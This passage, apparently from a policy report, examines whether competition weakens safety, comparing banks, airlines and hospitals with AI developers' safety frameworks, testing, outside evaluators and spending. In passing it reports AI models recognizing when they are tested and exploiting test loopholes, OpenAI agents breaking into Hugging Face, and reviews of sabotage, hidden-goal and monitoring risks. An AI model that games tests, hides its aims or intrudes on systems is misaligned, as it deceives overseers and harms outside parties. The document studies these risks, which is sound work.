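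Keeley's 1988 draft uses data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks whose shares were worth more relative to their assets, which Keeley took as a sign of market power, held more capital and looked safer to uninsured lenders. This is consistent with the explanation that market power makes banks more cautious. But a high share price can also reflect good management, and banks had other troubles in the 1980s besides competition.

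Market power can also make a bank riskier. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, point out that a bank with few rivals charges its borrowers more, and that higher interest rates push borrowers to take more risk. Take a business that borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project, which returns 120, and a risky one, which returns 132 half the time and otherwise nothing. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the business 15 and the risky one leaves it 13.50 on average, so it chooses the safe one. At 12%, the safe project leaves only 8 and the risky one leaves 10 on average, so it chooses the risky one. A bank with many borrowers can expect some of them to switch to riskier projects each time it raises its rates, but it may find the extra interest worth the extra defaults.

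The evidence from banks doesn't fully support either theory. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) tested both on Spanish banks in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* They found a nonlinear relationship between risk and competition as measured by market concentration. But when they measured pricing power directly, banks with more power over loan prices took less risk, as Keeley would expect.

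*Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) shows in theory that the best regulation also depends on how banks compete and who bears their losses. AI developers resemble banks in that their owners' losses are limited too. The closest AI equivalent of Boyd and De Nicoló's borrowers would be businesses that pay so much for a monopolist's AI that they spend less on checking its work, but nobody has measured whether businesses do this.

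### Airlines with thin profits

The argument for monopoly depends on higher profits leading to greater safety. Rose (1990) tested a similar claim in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using the records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had fewer accidents after more profitable years. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

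The link between profit and safety was at least as strong when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it is unlikely that good managers simply produce both. The link was strongest for the smaller airlines, which lost money on average in the 1980s. For them, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents (dangerous events that stop short of an accident). For the largest airlines, profit had no clear effect on accidents.

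Rose measured profits rather than competition. The data show no rise in accident risk after Congress let airlines compete on price from 1978. Aircraft technology kept improving and the Federal Aviation Administration kept enforcing its safety rules, so price competition could reduce profits without undoing the gains in safety. Passengers contributed little to those gains. Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it may be the most important quality of a flight.

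A newer study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the idea that richer airlines are safer. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10% that profits differed from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Managers close to a target may be tempted to cut spending if nobody will notice for a while. That could happen as easily at a rich monopoly that has promised investors even higher profits as at a company struggling to survive.

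The airline results suggest that, in AI too, slack matters most to firms that have almost none. Frontier developers, which can raise billions from investors, look more like the large airlines, while companies that sell access to open-weight models look more like the small ones.

### Experiments on competition and honesty

Industries differ in many ways besides competition, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate competition's effect. Experiments can vary competition alone, but the result of any one experiment may depend on details of its design. To address this, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, invited many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They ran 45 of the designs online, with over 18,000 randomly assigned participants.

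Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from the groups that competed and one from the groups that did not, the person who competed would behave worse at most 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Results also varied between study designs much more than chance would explain, so the details of a situation seem to matter more than whether people are competing.

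The online experiment lasted a few minutes and paid participants small sums, so it couldn't reproduce the pressure on executives trying to save a company, or the influence of reputations and regulators. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that competition corrupts people wherever it occurs. The larger effects in real industries probably come from what competition rewards there.

### Sorting the cases

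The table sorts the industries by the four conditions. The entries are simplified, and the last column shows the direction of the evidence, not its strength.

| Industry | Can buyers see safety? | Is price free to fall? | Is there a floor? | Do accidents cost output? | With more competition or thinner margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injectable drugs | No | Yes | Yes, with uneven inspections | Yes, but at thin margins | Quality problems and shortages |
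| Nuclear reactors | No | Yes | Strict | Yes, at high margins | No worse, perhaps better |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | Yes | Some | Little | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | No | Some | Little | Fewer deaths |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want leniency | No | Easy to evade | No | More false passes |
| Credit ratings | Slowly, and the payer wants leniency | Partly | Weak | No | Higher, less accurate ratings (disputed) |
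| Banks | Insured customers don't look | Yes | Some | Only if the bank fails | More risk (disputed) |
| Airlines | Hardly | Since 1978 | Strict | Partly | More accidents at small airlines with thin profits |

No single condition decides the outcome. Price competition did harm in hospitals and probably in injectable drugs, where buyers could see the price but not the quality. It did no clear harm in nuclear power, where minimum safety standards were strict and shutting down a reactor was expensive. Fixed prices helped patients but led garages to compete by being lenient. So the first condition should require buyers to want safety as well as see it.

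AI only partly meets the conditions for safe competition. Buyers can see whether a model makes frequent mistakes in their own work, but not whether it would behave well in a rare emergency, and some would like fewer safeguards. Prices can fall freely, though frontier developers still earn a margin on each sale. Governments have begun to write rules that set a safety floor, such as the EU's AI Act, but they don't have the decades of experience with AI that they have with reactors and aircraft.

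An accident's effect on an AI developer's output depends on who gets hurt. If a model deletes customers' files, those customers will stop using it, and the developer may have to withdraw it until engineers find the fault. If a model helps a criminal defraud strangers, the developer can keep running it, and the paying customers may never hear about the fraud. Developers can also often replace a faulty model with an older one, which the owner of a reactor can't do. AI would be more like nuclear power if regulators could order a developer to stop selling a model after either kind of incident.

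Different parts of the AI market therefore resemble different industries. Selling access to open-weight models is most like making injectable drugs, because the products are identical, buyers can't easily see their quality, and sellers have little profit to lose. Competing for users who dislike restrictions is like emissions testing. The ordinary reliability of frontier models is the most hopeful case, because many customers want it, can check it and will pay for it.

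### Why catastrophes don't fit

These industries provide much weaker evidence about catastrophic or irreversible harm. Researchers could study them because failures were common enough to count. Even in aviation, Rose had to combine fatal accidents with less serious ones, because the average airline in the sample had only one fatal accident every six years. The nuclear studies count small safety events, not meltdowns. A company that prevents small failures may also prevent large ones, but the two can have different causes. Small failures at a reactor interrupt its output, so the owner has a reason to prevent them even if nobody is worried about a meltdown.

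The pressures that kept firms careful also depend on firms suffering losses when they fail and on others learning from those failures. An airline that crashes a plane loses customers, and investigators find out why it crashed. Bank owners can lose their capital and their charter. After an irreversible AI catastrophe, there might be no customers to leave, no regulator to change the rules and no company to fine. Even a lesser AI disaster could cause far more harm than the company's assets could cover. Banking is the closest comparison, because a failing bank can damage others and its owners' losses are limited, but governments can rescue banks and repay depositors.

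A good record would also be weak evidence about whether competition had made such a catastrophe more likely. If competition doubled the annual chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the chance of going twenty years without a catastrophe would fall only from 98% to 96%.

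## What AI companies have done under competition

Since 2023, AI companies have published a great deal about safety but almost nothing about how much they spend on it. Most of the evidence therefore consists of the promises each company made, its later changes to them, and the reasons it gave for those changes. Those reasons warrant some caution because companies have an incentive to blame rivals when they weaken a safeguard and to present a new safeguard as voluntary.

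### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work later told Fortune that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

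The promise was also smaller than it sounds. It was for a fixed amount of computing power, and a company could keep such a promise even as the share it spent on safety shrank. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would have had 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. Once the company was using 250 units a year, those 5 would be only 2% of the total.

The timing counts against the argument that monopolies take more care. In late 2023 OpenAI had the best model and most of the market, which made it closer to a monopoly than any frontier developer has been since. If a comfortable lead makes a company invest generously in safety, OpenAI should have done so then.

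But OpenAI's lead earned it little rent. It depended on investors' money, chips were scarce, and serving ChatGPT's users took a lot of them. The team may also have lost influence for reasons unrelated to rivals, since Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, shortly after these reports.

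A race to be first should produce this kind of change, because shorter testing saves time more than money. However, the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was, since software that does in an afternoon what used to take people weeks would shorten testing without weakening it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. OpenAI also promised to continue slower examinations by experts.

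Testing has also become harder for reasons unrelated to deadlines. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A monopolist's testers would have the same problem, though they might have more time to deal with it.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

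The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the danger is already high. If a rival's model can help people make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less risk than the first did. OpenAI could then honestly conclude that loosening its own safeguards would change little. If several companies reasoned this way, they would all loosen their safeguards towards those of the least careful company, much as the most reckless developer in Polborn's model sets the level of restrictions for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would stop it from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but it could still come close.

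The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but not that it had cut any. In the same update, OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuading and manipulating people from the framework, and said it would handle this through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Competition might explain that change too, but OpenAI may just have wanted to keep the framework for the most severe harms.

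### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability, and it committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update to the policy so far.

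In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) puts more weight on other problems. It explains that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

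Anthropic also blamed governments' shift towards competitiveness and growth. It added that some future requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited a report on protecting models from the most capable foreign spies, in which the research organization RAND judged the strictest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

A monopolist would have faced the same ambiguous tests and spies. If it had paused until its security was good enough, it would have lost some income, whereas Anthropic might have lost its place at the frontier. Competition made the old answer to these technical problems, which was to stop, much riskier commercially, though it didn't cause the problems.

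Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic had met its stricter safeguard requirements since May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. It therefore gave up the promise because it expected the race to get worse, before it had been forced to choose between pausing and falling behind.

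In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation, and reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. A broken promise can do harm even if no safeguard has changed yet. Other developers now have less reason to believe that a rival will stop when it says it will. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that belief can determine whether firms race to disaster.

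### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could do the work of its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

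The second commitment is fragile because it requires every relevant competitor to be careful. If three competitors each have an independent 80% chance of making a convincing safety case, the chance that all three make one is only 51%. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share-sale filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Its commitment to delay when it is alone in the lead would be hard to trigger, however, because it requires clear evidence that no rival is close, and Anthropic is unlikely to have that while OpenAI sells a model of similar ability.

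Many other changes to the policy have no obvious connection with competition, and some made it stricter:

- In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to run tests often instead of improving them.
- In May 2025, it stopped requiring its stricter security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first put that standard into effect. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees.
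- In April 2026, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to look after the public's interest in the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports.
- In July 2026, it required itself to disclose when it removes material from a public report. It also stopped promising every regular employee the complete version, and now promises it to at least 200 people. One reason was the growth of its staff.

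The May 2025 change looks convenient because it relaxed a standard just as the company had to meet it. But a monopolist with a self-imposed deadline would have been tempted to do the same.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards. It counts this as a partial success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage these risks are still voluntary.

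Governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks, so it is hard to tell how much the companies were imitating one another. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit of November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and Google DeepMind had released its own only days earlier. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. Anthropic thinks the voluntary frameworks helped to shape these laws, which is plausible. If so, the early frameworks mattered partly because they gave governments a model.

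Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. Ten months after OpenAI published its clause about careless rivals, Anthropic made its strongest commitments depend on what competitors do. It is not known whether OpenAI's clause influenced Anthropic's decision. A race to the top requires companies to copy the strictest parts of each other's policies, and nothing guarantees that they will.

A framework also costs less than a safeguard. Better evidence comes from protections that are expensive and that most customers have no reason to pay for. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Its researchers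 reported in early 2025 that one version increased the computing power needed to answer questions by about 24%.

That is a real cost in a market where several companies sell similar models, and the safeguard mostly protects outsiders. The second premise of the monopoly argument implies that sellers without rent would drop such a safeguard. Anthropic kept it, probably because it had a margin on each sale, managers who cared, and some fear of what a disaster would do to the company. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

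### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies seemed closest to a race to the top in the autumn of 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in an essay that also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic let in a team from the nonprofit METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

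The table compares the terms, which come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's longer account, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams |
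| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limited access |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
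| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

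Several researchers think OpenAI's arrangement falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By December, Apollo had warned that the limits on its access might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

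OpenAI matched the visible part of Anthropic's promise within days, but only some of the part that was hard to see. This is the familiar problem of hidden quality. Newspapers can report that a company has given evaluators access, but few readers will compare how many messages each company lets evaluators read.

Even the visible part had causes other than rivalry. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and both companies had pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as meeting the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

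The evaluators may not be able to restrain AI companies. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a large difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

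### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. It usually agreed with the company's conclusion but criticized the evidence for it as weak.

In March, METR (2026) found that a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the survey alone. It agreed only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model wasn't capable enough.

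In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, again mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

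METR was most convinced by the argument that a company's models are too weak to do serious harm. That argument becomes less convincing with each new model, because every competitor is trying to make its models stronger. Companies would have to replace it with safeguards such as better monitoring, but METR found their work in these areas inadequate.

The November reviews concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, the company's public report had put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A factor of two matters because it is part of the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"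 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Competition most clearly affected what the public could read. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company without rivals would have had much less reason to hide that evidence, although it might still have worried about spies. The removals may have made the race a little safer by not helping other developers speed up, but the public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

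Anthropic showed its evaluators a single report for the October review and a wide range of internal data in November, while competing with OpenAI for customers, staff and the government's trust. A monopolist might not have given METR any access. But competition created pressure both to let evaluators in and to keep their findings secret, and it is hard to say which pressure was stronger.

### How little anyone knows about spending

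No frontier developer regularly publishes the share of its money, staff or computing power that goes to safety. The few available figures cover small parts of the total.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives one of the largest figures for safety spending. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI from inside companies. For Anthropic, that is about $50 million a quarter, or 0.3% of the $17.6 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026. The $1 billion leaves out its alignment research, its classifiers and its own testing, so the share spent on safety must be higher, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is 1% or 10%.

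Outside evaluators work on a much smaller scale than AI companies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly what Anthropic spends in nine hours. The money is for studying many risks and several companies.

Publications are easier to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University has estimated that about 2% of AI research papers concern safety. But this figure covers the whole field, most of which is in universities. Papers are also a misleading measure of what companies do, because a developer under pressure might continue its safety research but stop publishing it to avoid helping rivals. Its public-good safety would then fall to zero even if its budget stayed the same.

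Even with better disclosure, companies could define safety spending in different ways. Suppose a company spends 5% of its model budget on testing for dangerous abilities, 3% on long-term alignment research and 20% on training the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It could report a safety share of 28%. The share would be closer to 8% on Dafoe's stricter definition, which excludes safety work that also improves the product. A company that wanted to look careful could therefore raise its figure considerably by relabelling work it already planned to do.

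### Rich companies and poor ones

If financial slack were the main reason companies are careful, Google and Meta should be the safest developers. In 2024, Google's parent company made a profit of $100 billion and Meta made $62 billion, mostly from advertising. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI relied on investors, and DeepSeek relied on the hedge fund that founded it.

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts grades AI companies on their safety frameworks, testing, openness and other practices. These are the December 2025 grades for the six companies.

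| Company | Where its money came from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and AI sales | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and AI sales | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising | C |
| xAI | Mostly investors | D |
| Meta | Advertising | D |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund | D |

The two highest grades went to companies with no economic rent. Money alone can't explain the differences within each group, where companies with similar funding got very different grades. Google did better than Meta, and Anthropic did much better than xAI.

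Ratings published in July 2025 by the French nonprofit SaferAI show a similar pattern. Anthropic scored 35% for risk management and OpenAI 33%, ahead of Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. Meta scored slightly higher than Google here, so the order of the two rich companies depends on the rater, but neither ranked first.

Both ratings probably overrate Anthropic because they depend heavily on what companies publish. A developer that writes long reports about its risks will score better than one that does the same work without publishing it. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organization, and its president is Max Tegmark, whom Fortune asked about OpenAI's clause. The grades are a year old, so they don't reflect Anthropic's dropped promise or the attack on Hugging Face.

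Managers' priorities fit the ranking better than money does. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and they recruited people who shared their concerns. Meta's leaders long preferred to publish their models' parameters, which makes some safeguards impossible to enforce. But the influence of managers' priorities is hard to separate from that of customers. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which want more safety than consumers do, so it may be careful partly because that helps it sell to them.

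Google also faced pressure to move quickly, despite its wealth. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the model card describing its safety tests only about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. It may have finished the tests on time and only published the document late. But a company with $100 billion of profit could easily have paid someone to write the card sooner, so Google lacked time rather than money.

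Money still matters. A company that is running out of it will cut things its managers value, as the small airlines in Rose's study seem to have done. Frontier developers haven't been in that position, because investors have been willing to cover their losses. Once a company has enough money to survive, its managers' priorities seem to matter more than how much money it has, which is roughly what the fourth premise leaves out.

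### Other explanations for the same changes

The effect of competition on AI companies from 2023 to 2026 is hard to isolate. Competitors caught up with OpenAI at about the same time as American politics turned against regulation, models became more dangerous, and companies grew quickly. Any of these changes could have affected how a company behaved.

Some changes fit one explanation better than the others. The embedded evaluators came after an attack that frightened the public, so new evidence about risk probably mattered at least as much as competition. The growth of Anthropic's staff plausibly explains its decision to show complete risk reports to fewer employees. Competition is a fairly good explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because the company gave that reason itself and the promise would have been easier to keep without rivals.

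Anthropic may also have given up the promise with investors in mind. It sold shares to the public nine months later, and buyers might have paid less for a company committed to stopping under conditions it couldn't predict. No published evidence shows that this influenced the decision. If it did, monopoly wouldn't solve the problem, since a monopoly's shareholders have even more income to lose from a pause.

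## Policies for safety spending without monopoly

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its rivals had promised nothing similar. A monopoly would have no rivals, but a rule that bound all AI companies, or an agreement among them, could also remove the disadvantage of being careful.

Developers spend too little on safety when customers can't see it, when careful work would make them fall behind in a race, or when the benefit goes to outsiders. Few policies correct all three failures. The table shows what each policy would do if it worked as intended.

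| Policy | Hidden quality | Rush to be first | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Corrects | Corrects if they cover timing | Corrects |
| Liability | Corrects | Helps | Corrects up to the value of the firm |
| Agreements among competitors | Helps, through shared tests | Corrects | Helps |
| Promise to assist the leader | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Windfall clause | No effect | Helps | No effect |
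| Cautious public developer | Helps | May help | Helps |
| Fee-funded matchmaker | No effect | Helps | Helps, through research |

### Minimum standards

In the earlier example, hidden safety measures cost each of two sellers 1 per unit. A law requiring those measures would stop either seller from undercutting the other by leaving them out. The price would stay at 10 instead of falling to 9, and buyers would pay for the protection. This works even in a pure commodity market, where no seller earns rent.

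But breaking the rule must be unprofitable. A seller saves 1 per unit by leaving out the safety, so if inspectors catch one offender in twenty, the fine must exceed 20 per unit, twice the price of the service. Few commodity sellers could pay that, so a standard for hidden safety needs frequent inspections as well as large fines.

The European Union's AI Act sets such a standard for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that these duties raise minimum standards in a coordinated way. Under the Act's timetable, the duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has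 been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about eleven days' sales. A developer that expected to gain more than that from an early release might break the rules and pay the fine. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat.

The United States has relied on voluntary testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June told agencies to develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government confidential access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted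 partners. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) reports that the review period was cut from 90 days, and that an earlier proposal resembled the approval process for new medicines.

A White House meeting in August produced a framework for these reviews, but the government kept it private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The system may also be less voluntary than it looks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

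A compulsory review would slow the race more than a voluntary one. If every developer must wait 30 days, a developer that finishes 20 days ahead of its rival keeps that lead. If the wait is optional, a developer that skips it gains 30 days on a rival that doesn't. Secrecy weakens the effect further, because developers can't tell whether their rivals face the same rules. A review before release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally to build the next ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going beyond the current framework, with independent evaluation and a legal power for governments to block dangerous deployments.

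The main objection to minimum standards is that they can protect large companies from new competitors. A $20 million test would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it could use up everything a start-up has raised. Exempting smaller models avoids this, though the exemption becomes riskier as training becomes more efficient. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the cost of reaching a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model built two years from now, just under the limit, could match one that needs eight times as much training today.

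### Liability and its limit

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, including harm to outsiders. This gives the company a reason to find the cheapest precautions that work, so officials don't have to identify them in advance, as they would to set a standard. It also gives the company a reason to slow down if rushing would cost more in damages than it would bring in through sales.

This incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof" problem. Suppose an AI disaster would cause 1,000 in harm and the company responsible is worth 100. A precaution costing 5 would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. This would save society 10 on average, but it would save the company only 1, because the company can lose at most 100. The company therefore doesn't buy the precaution.

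Liability gives a larger company more reason to take the precaution. If four such companies merged into one worth 400, the precaution would save it 4, which is closer to the cost but still below it. A commodity seller worth 10 would save only 0.1. Liability therefore encourages safety spending least among commodity sellers, for whom reputation is also the weakest incentive.

Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that had to cover the full 1,000 would save 10 on average if the company took the precaution, so it could offer a discount larger than the precaution's cost of 5. But the insurer has to be able to check that the company has taken the precaution and estimate the risk, and some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage because they can't.

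American nuclear law offers a partial model. Each reactor owner must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all owners contribute to a shared pool. This gives owners a reason to care about safety at each other's plants. However, the law caps the industry's total liability, so the public would still bear part of the cost of the largest disasters. If a disaster left no court to award damages, only a payment made in advance could work, such as the deposit Tan proposes.

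### What competitors may agree to

Developers could also solve the problem among themselves, but antitrust law limits the agreements they can make. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, without considering the parties' reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

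Felstead identifies four concerns when AI companies work together on safety: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing sensitive business information. The table applies the general principles to the main forms of cooperation that Felstead describes. Its estimates of legal risk are rough, because the risks depend on the details and no court has settled them.

| Form of cooperation | Benefit for safety | Legal risk |
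|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Finds faults that one company misses | Low |
| Sharing incidents and near-misses | Prevents repeated mistakes | Low, if companies leave out business plans |
| Sharing alignment methods | Spreads techniques and avoids duplicate work | Low to moderate |
| Pooling computing power for safety work | Helps smaller developers test their models | Moderate |
| Setting common standards | Makes safety easier to compare | Moderate, if the standards shut out rivals |
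| Pausing development when tests find a danger | Gives everyone time to fix it | High |

Companies have tried the safer forms of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed that year to share information. The forum has published little about how the sharing works, so its effect is hard to judge.

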